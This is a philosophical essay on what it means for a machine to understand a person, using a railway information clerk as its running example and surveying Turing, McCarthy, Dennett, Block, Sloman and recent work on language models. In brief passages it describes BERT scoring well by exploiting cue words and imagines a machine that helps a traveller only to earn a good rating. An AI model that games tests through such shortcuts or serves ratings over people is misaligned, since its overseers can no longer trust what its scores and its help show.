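# When a machine can be said to understand a person

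## What is claimed when a machine is said to understand a person

When people say that an assistant on their phone or computer understood them, or that it missed the point, they are making an *attribution of understanding*, which is an observer's claim that a given system understands a given target. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century over what it takes to understand another person, and psychologists and computer scientists have taken up the argument now that machines hold conversations and carry out requests. The argument overlaps with the better-known dispute over whether machines understand language, but the two are distinct because someone can follow every word of a request and still misjudge the person who made it.

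A traveller at a railway station asks the clerk at the information desk, "When does the Montreal train leave?", and he answers, "At 6:15, from platform 7." The exchange is lightly altered from one in Perrault, Allen and Cohen's *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978), which treats conversation as a matter of plans. On their account, a cooperative listener infers the speaker's goal, adopts it and looks for obstacles to it. The traveller wants to catch the train, so she has to reach the right platform in time. Nothing in her question suggests that she knows which platform it is, so the clerk tells her before she has to ask.

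Sometimes the literal answer is the wrong one to give. Perrault and colleagues give the example of someone asking where the nearest service station is. If the station is closed, "Two blocks east" is true but misleading, and "It's closed" is more helpful even though it gives no location. A listener who answers this way has grasped something about the person as well as the sentence, and so has the clerk. He grasped that the traveller means to board, that she needs to know the platform to do so, and that she probably doesn't know it. He doesn't know why she is going to Montreal or whether she is glad to go, and he doesn't need to for his purposes.

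The clerk behind the desk could also be a machine. *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (Allen and Perrault, 1979) described a program that played a clerk at a station's information booth. Today the machine would probably be a *language model*, a neural network that developers train to predict text and usually train further to converse and carry out tasks. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes the first stage of training, in which the network learns to predict hidden parts of enormous quantities of writing, as producing a complex statistical model of how words and phrases go together. When such models were newer, researchers were split over whether they could understand even language. In a 2022 survey, 480 researchers in language processing answered whether a model trained only on text could ever do so in some nontrivial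 sense; 51% said yes and 49% said no.

Suppose a traveller asks a machine when a train leaves, and it prints "At 6:15, from platform 7." The machine might have worked out that she wants to board. Or a designer might have written a template that adds a platform number to every departure time, whoever is asking. She gets the same answer either way, which leaves open whether the machine understood her.

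### A system, a target and a relation

The question of when a machine can be said to understand a person is too vague to answer as it stands. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make it more precise without defending any one theory of understanding. The paper treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so that every claim has the form "S understands T", and asks whoever makes the claim to specify S, T and the relation they mean.

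Whether it is true that a machine understands a person can depend on which system the claim is about. The claim may concern language models as a class, or one particular trained model. It may concern that model together with the resources it uses as it runs, such as the live departure board, without which no model could supply tonight's platform. It may also concern a larger arrangement, such as a model that drafts replies and a human clerk who checks them. The understanding need not belong to any one part of that arrangement, so the claim can be true of the whole arrangement but false of the model.

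Anyone who claims that a machine understands a person should be equally careful to specify what about the person it understands. Understanding the traveller could mean understanding what she wants at this moment, why she is anxious, or what she cares about in life. The clerk's answer is good evidence of the first kind of understanding but almost none of the others.

Chen and colleagues sort existing theories of the understanding relation into two main families. *Model-based* accounts hold that understanding depends on a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. *Ability-based* accounts hold that it depends on what the system can do, such as make predictions, solve problems or say what would have happened had things been different. Each has a known weakness. We would hesitate to say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if they kept misapplying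 it, even if a brain scan showed the law encoded in their head. Having the right internal contents therefore seems insufficient if they don't guide what the system does. Ability-based accounts have trouble specifying how far we can generalize from a run of good answers. A machine that has handled a thousand questions about departures well may understand travellers in general, or only those who ask about departures.

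Two further requirements can be added to either family. One is that the model or ability must have come about through the right kind of contact with the target. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. A second Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the therapist understands Alex but not her double is giving weight to history, since nothing inside the machine differs. Whether history matters seems to depend on the kind of understanding at stake. Nobody would deny that the station clerk understands the traveller just because they have never met.

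The other requirement concerns experience. It is plausible that understanding a grieving person requires putting oneself in their place, and that this involves some sense of what grief is like. The requirement seems excessive for finding a platform, but how much of understanding a person resembles finding a platform is disputed.

### What understanding consists in, and what is only a sign of it

Chen and colleagues use an example from physics to bring out a distinction on which much of the dispute turns. Imagine two systems that predict how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a finite table of observed distances and reads off the entry. EQUATION computes

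d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a fall of two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real falls recorded in the table. On an imagined assessment LOOK-UP is therefore right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on only 76%.

Two scientists disagree about which system has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark says LOOK-UP, because she thinks understanding consists partly or wholly in good performance. Her colleague Dr Decode says EQUATION, because it captures how time and distance depend on each other, and he treats the scores as indirect evidence at best. They agree on every fact about the two systems but disagree about what *constitutes* understanding and what merely *indicates* it, which more testing of the same sort will not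 settle.

Suppose the table covers only whole seconds, and someone asks about a fall of two and a half seconds. EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, and LOOK-UP returns nothing. An ability-based account can therefore also favour EQUATION, provided it counts performance on new cases as well as on the original list. The two scientists could then reach the same verdict for different reasons. Dr Benchmark would count success on new cases as part of the understanding itself, while Dr Decode would treat it as better evidence of what is inside the machine.

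The template at the station desk is similar to LOOK-UP, and new cases reveal its limits in the same way. Suppose the evening train is cancelled. A clerk who knows what the traveller wants says that there won't be another until tomorrow, and might mention the bus. Or suppose a man asks about the Montreal train because he is meeting his mother off it. He needs an arrival time, but the template gives a departure time.

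A sign of understanding that is reliable in people may be unreliable in machines. Mitchell and Krakauer describe how BERT, an early language model, came close to human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then discovered that certain words in the answer options, such as "not", helped to predict which option was right. When they altered the test to remove those cues, BERT did about as well as random guessing. For a person, the original score would have been fair evidence of following an argument. John Searle expressed a related worry about answers that come from following rules in his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages from an instruction book.

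The distinction matters in practice when the target is human. Chen and colleagues picture four scientists debating whether an AI system understands anxiety. One cites its internal representations, another its test results, and a third its training and interactions with the world, while the fourth asks whether it experiences anything. Until they say what they mean by understanding, they will argue about different things, and a decision on whether to let the system treat patients could depend on the outcome. Which kind of understanding matters also depends on the system's purpose. People who want a tool may care mostly about performance. They may want more from a therapist, teacher or companion, and Chen and colleagues think history and experience plausibly matter more in those roles.

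### How a person differs from a falling object

Understanding a person is partly like understanding a falling object. *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue* (Grimm, 2017) describes a child who sees a helium balloon rise for the first time. She wonders whether it rose because of its colour, the time of day or the man who let go of it, and after further observation she settles on the gas. She now has some understanding of the event, because she can tell which changes would have altered it. In a human mind, beliefs, desires and fears also depend on one another, and a person can grasp some of those dependencies. The clerk, for example, could say what he would have answered if the traveller had been meeting someone instead of leaving.

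But the balloon has no reasons for rising. The traveller has a reason for asking, and her reason decides what counts as a good answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces a long tradition, from Giambattista Vico to R. G. Collingwood, which holds that people call for a distinctive kind of understanding because they have a perspective of their own, made up of thoughts, goals and frustrations, which others can try to reconstruct from within. That perspective may also contain mistakes and gaps. The clerk has to keep what the traveller believes apart from what he knows himself, and Perrault and colleagues show that this takes some precision. Write B for "the traveller believes that". Then

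B(there is some x such that the train leaves from platform x)

says only that she believes the train has a platform, whereas

there is some x such that B(the train leaves from platform x)

says that she has a particular platform in mind. When she comes to the desk the first is true of her and the second is not, and the clerk's extra words are useful for exactly that reason.

People also change their goals, often in response to what others tell them. When the traveller hears that there is no train until tomorrow, she may start to want a hotel. An accurate understanding of her can be out of date a minute later, and a machine that relies only on her first request will keep helping her with something she no longer wants.

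People can say that someone has misread them. Grimm imagines a visitor from a distant part of the universe who studies a human being and works out how the person's beliefs, desires and actions depend on one another. The human might still complain that the visitor does not "really" understand him. The complaint is a kind of evidence that natural science lacks, since the objects a physicist studies cannot object to the physicist's account of them. It does not settle the matter, though, because people can be wrong about themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites critical theorists who hold that people often cannot see the sources of their own behaviour, which may be motives they do not acknowledge or the workings of power and money. If the traveller says "that's not what I wanted", the clerk has good reason to think again, though the traveller may be wrong.

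All this makes it hard to understand anyone completely. The novelist Flannery O'Connor wrote in a letter that she loved a lot of people and understood none of them. Grimm replies that she must have meant full understanding, and that understanding comes in degrees, since one can take up another person's outlook more or less successfully. Accounts differ on what makes understanding deeper. On a model-based view it may rest on more basic principles, and on an ability-based view it covers a wider range of situations. With machines, though, a single scale from shallow to deep can mislead. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that human understanding generally builds up smoothly from beginner to expert, while AI systems can be superhuman at some tasks and fail at very basic ones. We assume that a human clerk who can sort out a missed connection across three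 railway companies can also tell an arrival from a departure, but with a machine we have to check that separately.

### Goals, conditions and views

A *goal* is a state of affairs that a system organises its behaviour to bring about or maintain. One of the traveller's goals is to be on the 6:15. She wants the platform number so that she can board, and she wants to board so that she can reach Montreal. She also wants a coffee, which conflicts with both and which she will give up if time is short. Her *goal structure* consists of these relations between her goals, including which serve others, which conflict and which take priority. Her *current goal* is what she is trying to achieve now. It differs from her standing values (she may care a great deal about punctuality) and from the literal words of her request, which mention only a time.

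A *representation* is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses as a guide to it. A car's fuel gauge, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the difference between a representation and what it represents. The driver reads the gauge but forms a belief about the petrol. The definition also requires use. If something inside the station machine varied with what travellers want but did not affect its replies, the machine would carry information about their goals without representing them in this sense.

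With these terms it is possible to state three conditions that a machine behind the desk might have to meet.

- The machine regulates its own pursuit of goals, detecting deviations and correcting them without outside direction at each step. This concerns the clerk's staying with the task, as when he sees the traveller set off towards platform 1 and calls her back.
- The machine's goals have a structure comparable to ours. This concerns the clerk's sense of what matters to a traveller and in what order, which he may owe to having had trains of his own to catch.
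- The machine has represented what this person wants now. This concerns the platform number, which the clerk added because he took this particular woman to be boarding.

There are four views of what a machine needs in order to understand a person. The first is that sensible behaviour is enough: a machine that deals with travellers as a perceptive clerk would, across a wide enough range of cases, understands them. The second requires the right inner workings, so two machines could give the same good answers though only one of them understands. The third is that a machine can understand a person's purposes only if it has purposes of its own, meaning goals that matter to the machine itself and not just to its designer or user. The fourth is that understanding a person requires sharing some human concerns or experience, such as knowing what it is like to be stranded overnight in a strange city.

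## The view that sensible behaviour is enough

Some people who hold that sensible behaviour is enough mean that it is strong evidence that a machine understands a person. Others mean that behaving sensibly is what understanding a person consists of. An argument for the first claim need not support the second.

### Judging a machine as we judge one another

The best-known argument for relying on behaviour comes from Turing (1950). *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposes replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a human.

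Turing gave his reason for trusting behaviour in a reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, taken to the extreme, this standard would mean that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. It would also prevent anyone from knowing that another person thinks. Rather than argue about this endlessly, he wrote, people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

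The traveller at the station relies on that convention. She cannot look inside the clerk's head, so she judges from what he says and does that he understands she wants to board. If a machine says and does the same, it seems she should reach the same verdict about it to be consistent. But the clerk also has the same kind of brain as she does and has had to catch trains himself, so she can reason from her own case to his more easily than to the machine's. Even so, anyone who credits the clerk with understanding but not the machine has to name the difference beyond behaviour and explain why it matters to understanding.

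Turing also described a test that comes closer to understanding than the game does. Examiners hold oral examinations to find out whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined examining a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says it wouldn't scan. It accepts that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind. The machine replies that he can't be serious, since a winter's day means a typical one. That reply includes a judgement about the examiner, that he does not mean his question, which he can confirm or deny.

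### When an attribution is legitimate and when it is useful

McCarthy (1979), a founder of artificial intelligence research, gave the view a more practical basis in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He asked when engineers could properly say that a program believes or wants something. He called such an attribution *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He called it *useful* when it helps us understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or helps us repair or improve it. One of his test cases is a customer who complains that a machine knows she wants a reservation to Boston and could give her one, but won't.

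When we say that the human clerk understood that the traveller wanted to board, we imply that the clerk would have mentioned a cancellation, and would have given an arrival time to the man who was meeting his mother. We can legitimately say the same of the machine only if it would have done these things too. Saying it of the template would mislead us, because the template would have done neither.

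Attributing beliefs and goals to a machine can be useful even to someone who knows exactly how it works. McCarthy considered a program whose complete code we have. Its current state may still be hard to observe, and a full simulation of the program and its surroundings may run a billion times too slowly to help. A prediction based on its beliefs and goals may need no computer at all. One of his examples was a time-sharing system, which divides a single computer among many users. If a user complains that the system won't run his program, the system may believe that he doesn't want to run it, or that he has used up his quota. The first guess amounts to saying that the machine has misunderstood what he wants. McCarthy observed that an engineer can often test such guesses with surprisingly little knowledge of the program's internal workings.

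He was more cautious about the word "understanding", which he found difficult partly because it is often unclear what is being understood. He suggested that understanding should involve knowing a collection of facts, including general laws that can be used to deduce the answers to questions. Understanding a traveller would then mean knowing some facts about her, and enough about how wants and beliefs lead people to act, to work out what she will need next.

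### The intentional stance at the station

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a procedure for attributing beliefs and desires, which he called the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to desire. We then predict that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett contrasted this with the *physical stance*, which predicts from a thing's material make-up and the laws of physics, and the *design stance*, which predicts from what its makers built it to do, assuming it is working properly.

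Suppose we take the intentional stance towards the machine at the information desk, whose purpose is to get people onto their trains. It can read the departure board, so it ought to believe that the Montreal train leaves at 6:15 from platform 7. It has the traveller's question, so it ought to believe that she wants to board and doesn't know the platform. If it wants her to catch the train, it will tell her both the time and the platform. The template passes this test too. But if the train moves to platform 3 while she is still at the desk, the intentional stance leads us to expect the machine to tell her at once, whereas the template does nothing until someone asks again. To predict the template's behaviour, we have to use the design stance and treat it as a device that adds a platform number to a departure time. On this view, then, a few good answers are not enough, and conduct can refute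 an attribution of beliefs and desires as well as support it.

When we say that a machine understands a person, we credit it with beliefs about what that person believes and wants, so the machine must itself do something like take the intentional stance towards her. McCarthy saw that a trip-planning program would have to do this, since it would need to ascribe knowledge to travel agents. He also noted that the machines of his day rarely had beliefs about beliefs.

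We can still ask whether the beliefs we assign in this way are real. Dennett compared them to an object's centre of gravity, an abstraction that no one could find by taking the object apart, but that still lets us predict correctly when the object will tip over.

Gordon Pask, a British cybernetician, defined intelligence as a property that an observer ascribes to a conversation, rather than to a machine, if the dialogue shows understanding. In his work on learning, the main sign of understanding was that a student could teach the material back to the teacher. Something similar happens at the desk when the traveller says, "So I go over the footbridge," and the clerk replies, "No, that's for platform 8." An observer can watch the two of them settle on one plan. This variant suits the topic because it considers how well the replies fit this particular woman rather than travellers in general.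 Its weakness is that a conversation can succeed through one party's effort alone. If the traveller rephrases her question four times until the template prints what she needs, the conversation has reached the right result, but the machine has contributed almost nothing to the understanding in it.

### From a chatbot's answers to its beliefs and goals

*Interpretationism* turns the stance into a theory of what beliefs and desires are. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They are interested in how language models use new names. Some people regard the models as something like photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on what humans have written. New sentences are compatible with this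 view, since their meaning may derive from the human texts a model learned from. It is more difficult to explain how a name the model coins for a new thing can refer to that thing, because no human author ever used the name that way. The difficulty disappears if the model intends to refer to the thing. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationists can offer this explanation without claiming that the model is conscious or intelligent.

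In *What are large language models doing*, Frankish (2024) sets aside whether models understand what they say, because understanding is hard to define even in people. He sort of understands a sentence about elm, ash and beech trees, for example, though he couldn't tell one tree from another. Whether a model answers for the kind of reasons people have when they speak seems to him a more tractable question. People ask a question, for instance, because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may be able to tell them.

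Cappelen and Dever (2025) draw a much bolder inference in *Going Whole Hog*. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a request for help planning a weekend in Paris and responds with sensible suggestions. They then argue that having some mental features implies having others. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and believes what it knows. Answering is an action, actions have intentions behind them, and a system with intentions has the goal of carrying them out. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

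Someone might grant that a chatbot has correctly named Madrid as the capital of Spain but deny that it knows this. Cappelen and Dever reply that its run of correct answers then looks like a fluke, and we have no basis for relying on the next one. This reply doesn't work for simple machines like the template. We know how the template works, so we can rely on its next answer, and a thousand correct answers from it are no fluke. The reply is stronger for a system that handles requests nobody foresaw, because we have no comparably simple explanation for its success.

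Their argument also does not extend to understanding a person. It begins with understanding a question and ends with the machine's own beliefs and goals, and none of the connections they list concerns the person who asked. The argument would need another connection, perhaps that anything which reliably gives people what they wanted, and not just what they literally asked for, knows what they wanted. That is plausible in the same way as the others, but it requires evidence of whether people got what they wanted, which a record of correct answers does not provide.

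Cappelen and Dever insist that they treat conduct as evidence of a mind, not as what constitutes one. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent. In their view, Searle's Chinese Room and Ned Block's imagined machine that answers without any real thought show only that good conduct could mislead us, which we already knew. A sceptic still has to identify what these imagined systems lack and show that language models lack it too.

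The strength of the evidence depends on how well people detect minds. Cappelen and Dever put our reliability at well over 99%, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for an object. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced stock replies by simple rules, is a difficult case for them. They answer that it fooled people only briefly, if at all. In one transcript, a vice-president talking to ELIZA without knowing it was a chatbot lost patience after four of its sentences, whereas people have had very long conversations with language models. But we built up our good record in a world where almost everything that could hold a conversation was human. We may have been detecting people, and detecting minds only because people have them. Cappelen and Dever anticipate this objection and point out that we readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very strange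 bodies. That shows that we are willing to attribute minds, but not that we do so accurately. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, by Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), notes that chatbots can induce a strong sense of connection even in users who know that they are artificial. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a response to the argument, accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect anthropomorphising assumptions.

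Other philosophers who take the possibility of machine minds seriously consider more than behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

### What a Turing test measures

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party form of the game. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at a Californian university and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. An interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a human and a machine at the same time, and after at most five minutes chose which was human. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time.

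The machines were three language models and ELIZA. Two of the models played some games with a minimal instruction to pass as human and others with a longer instruction that gave them the persona of a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, usually replies in fewer than five words and does not claim to know much. Over 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human at the following rates.

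| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators in both groups judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human significantly more often than chance. Turing had predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Interrogators chose correctly 27% of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona, and 64% of the time without it.

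In nearly a quarter of ELIZA's games, interrogators comparing this set of simple rules with a live human judged ELIZA to be the human. This is limited evidence about how well people detect minds, because the interrogators were judging which party was human, not which had a mind. Some chose ELIZA because they did not expect an AI to be so rude. The result is therefore less damaging to Cappelen and Dever than it looks.

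The result is weak evidence that a machine understands the person it is talking to. The scoring doesn't depend on whether the machine had formed a correct picture of the interrogator. A witness could misjudge what she cared about, keep its replies short and still win. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate of success, but an instruction to use slang and say little is unlikely to have doubled the model's grasp of the people it was talking to. Interrogators also rarely tested for this kind of understanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%, and they most often cited style when explaining their verdicts. Some of their most accurate verdicts rested on a witness *not* knowing something, which is not a sign of understanding.

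Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness. They add that tricks of style cannot fully explain a machine's success, because it has to seem more human than a real person on the other half of the screen. That is fair, and keeping up a conversation does take some sensitivity to what the other person has just said. But the typical game lasted eight messages, and the interrogator's only practical aim was to find out who was human. The machine had to frustrate that aim, whereas a clerk has to work out an aim he doesn't know in advance and help the person achieve it.

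### Thermostats and rival interpretations

If a thing has a mind whenever the intentional stance fits it, even a thermostat seems to have one. It turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too warm, just as if it believed the room was cold and wanted it comfortable. McCarthy accepted this, partly as a provocation. He ascribed to the thermostat the goal that the room should be all right and three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heating is on. He thought talking this way had a modest benefit, because the same three beliefs describe thermostats that work by different mechanisms. Lederman and Mahowald also stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires. A stricter interpretationist can reply that we can already predict everything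 a thermostat does from the design stance, so attributing beliefs to it explains nothing further.

Even if a thermostat has beliefs, it does not understand anyone by this view's own standard. McCarthy saw no need to say that a thermostat which believes the room is too cold also understands the concept "too cold". Supposing that it also believes the householder is cold doesn't help us predict what it will do, since it heats an empty house in the same way. The machine clerk might understand the traveller, because we may need to suppose that it believes the traveller wants to board in order to predict what it will do when the train changes platform.

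The other objection is that different interpretations can fit the same behaviour. The machine might mention the platform because it wants the traveller to catch her train, or because it wants her to give it a good rating afterwards.

McCarthy proposed a way to handle rival accounts of what a machine believes. Let B be a way of assigning beliefs to a machine, so that B(s, p) means that the machine believes sentence p when it is in state s. B is a good assignment if the beliefs are fairly consistent and include their own obvious consequences. They should also change in reasonable ways, for instance in response to what the machine observes, and make its behaviour look rational given its goals. If two assignments explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so stones are assigned none. The machine then counts as believing p in state s if every reasonably good B assigns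 it that belief.

He did not expect good assignments to differ radically, and compared the task to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a cryptogram has only one solution, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A single question about a train is like a very short message, because both the template and the perceptive clerk fit it. A month of cancellations, missed connections and people meeting their mothers would rule out the template.

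Observing more of the machine's behaviour may not show whether it wants the traveller to catch her train or only wants a good rating, if helping her is always the best way to earn one. But on both interpretations the machine believes she wants to board, because it needs to know that whether it is seeking ratings or being kind. On McCarthy's rule it therefore has that belief, even if what the machine itself wants stays unsettled. It is harder to deal with a third interpretation, on which the machine aims only to produce whatever a good clerk would print next and has no beliefs about any actual traveller. An interpretationist can answer that nobody could work out what a good clerk would tell this particular woman without working out what she wants, so a machine with this aim would still have a belief about her. A critic will say that the machine might produce the clerk's answer in some other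 way, and that we would have to look inside it to find out.

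## The view that the right inner workings are needed

A machine could give a perceptive clerk's answers by looking them up, without working out what anybody wants. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined such a machine to defend *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. By intelligence he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. A machine without thoughts has no thoughts about what a traveller wants, so his argument is also relevant to whether a machine understands her.

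### A table of every sensible conversation

Block argues against the claim that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

1. People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour.
2. Some of these strings read as conversations in which one party's remarks are all sensible. A large team could in principle list them all, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
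3. A simple machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next remark it finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and prints a fourth, and so on.
4. The machine can therefore reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so the claim counts it as intelligent.
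5. But all it does is match strings. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and it matters how the replies come about.

Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead. The argument depends most on its fifth step, which Block supports with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and holds his own against both by copying each one's moves against the other. When we learn this, we stop thinking him a genius, but we haven't changed what we mean by "genius". Block adds that the same table would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers whose intelligence it could borrow, because its processing would be just as elementary.

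A machine at the station desk that used a lookup table would give the traveller the information about platform 7. It could even give her news of a cancellation, if its makers included every possible state of the departure board among its inputs. Thousands of the table's entries would concern people who want to board, but nothing in the machine would connect those entries.

An obvious reply is that nobody could build it. Suppose a traveller can send any of 1,000 messages at each of 20 turns, and the machine stores one reply for every sequence of messages it might have received. It needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third. For the twentieth it needs

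1,000²⁰ = (10³)²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

and the earlier turns together add only about a tenth of one per cent. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to hold ten billion entries. An hour of free conversation is far worse. Block considers an estimate with 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences to the hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

He answers that the machine only has to be possible in principle. The claim he is attacking says what intelligence *is*, so a single conceivable case of the capacity without the intelligence refutes it. If his opponents retreat to saying that the two always go together as a law of human psychology, he replies that physics rules out the table, because it limits how much information fits into a given space. The laws of psychology could be the same in a world with room for the table.

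This seems right as an answer to the definition. It is a much weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence, as Cappelen and Dever would point out, and the arithmetic even supports them, because a real machine that could handle any such conversation for twenty turns could not be using a complete table. But it might still be doing nothing impressive. Block observes that people misread, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to converse as well as most people might manage with a modest table and some tricks like ELIZA's.

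Someone who thinks behaviour is enough might add the condition that the machine must produce its replies without a search that grows explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block reports that Dennett favoured adding this condition. But it concerns what goes on inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism.

### What even a simple computer shares with us

Block admits he can't say much about what the table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing. Sloman, in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* (1985), doubted that understanding depends on any single thing. He thought the word "understanding" covers a cluster of capacities, that different people, animals and machines have different subsets of them, and that no sharp boundary separates things that understand from things that don't. Asking which capacities *real* understanding requires assumes that the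 everyday word is more precise than it is.

His cluster concerns a system's use of symbols to refer to things. A filing cabinet contains symbols but does nothing with them. An ordinary computer, even without an AI program, already does a good deal:

- It builds complex symbols from simple ones by rules, and what a complex symbol expresses depends on its parts.
- It uses an address to refer to a location in its memory, in the sense that the address makes its activity involve that location.
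- It uses some symbols for numbers, because it counts and adds with them, much as a young child uses a memorised sequence of number words.
- It compares, copies and changes its own symbols.
- It checks whether something is the case in its memory and acts only if it is.

Sloman held that these causal connections give the symbols a primitive meaning for the computer itself, whatever people take them to mean. AI programs of his day also had simple versions of other capacities, such as correcting errors in stored information, drawing inferences, and representing goals and plans.

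The things referred to in that list are inside the computer or, like numbers, abstract, but a traveller is neither. Sloman argued that referring to particular outside things requires some causal link, though the link can be indirect. He likened a program that has only a terminal, without cameras or mechanical arms, to a blind and paralysed person who can still talk and listen. Without any link, a system could think only about some possible world that happened to fit its descriptions. A station machine that had never received a message could at most think about travellers of a certain kind, but when this woman types her question, the machine gains a way of thinking about her in particular.

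Richer understanding also requires the system to keep beliefs, desires, plans and suppositions apart. Information has to matter to the system too, and Sloman thought this would require desires and preferences of its own and ways of generating and comparing motives. Without these, a machine might understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant", but nobody could trust it to mind children.

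He also had his own reason for caring about mechanism. Any set of tests is finite, but the claim that a machine understands has indefinitely many implications for how it would behave in untested cases. A table prepared by a programmer with extraordinary foresight might pass every test so far and then get the next question wrong. We would be unwise to rely on it just because it has worked until now, without knowing why.

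That is a good reason to treat the mechanism as a *sign* of how a machine will behave. But it doesn't count against Block's table, which by stipulation has an answer to everything for the full hour. Anyone who still denies that the table understands must hold that the mechanism is part of what understanding is.

### An internal model that does more than memorise

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a more exact account of what the table lacks. In Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of a target to the extent that it meets four conditions. The system contains an internal model that is adequate for its purposes. The model tracks the property without memorising it. Stable links, which Freeborn calls *bridge principles*, connect the model to the target. The system can use the model to derive roughly correct predictions about the property.

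At the station, the links would include the live departure feed, the step that turns typed words into numbers a network can process, and the step that turns its output back into a sentence. These links must already be in place and run automatically. An observer can't add them later to make the machine's internal states count as the right ones.

To say what memorising is, Freeborn compares lengths of description. Let D be some data, H a hypothesis about them, and L the number of bits it takes to write something down. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if

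L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D | H) is what remains to be written down once we have the hypothesis. A table saves nothing, because it grows with every case it covers. A short rule, such as that people who ask when a train leaves usually want to board it and need to know the platform, takes care of a great many cases and leaves only the exceptions to record. EQUATION did the same for falling objects.

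Compression isn't enough, because a system can also compress its data by relying on an accidental cue. Freeborn therefore proposes a test of robustness. If we vary features that make no difference to the property, the system's predictions should stay about the same. For example, misspelling "Montreal" doesn't change whether a traveller wants to board, so it should have little effect on the system's predictions.

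A small network can memorise its training examples at first and learn a general method later in training. Freeborn repeats, in modified form, an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 55 + 71 = 13. The network soon got every training sum right but failed on sums it hadn't seen. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. It had learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotation, a method that works for every pair.

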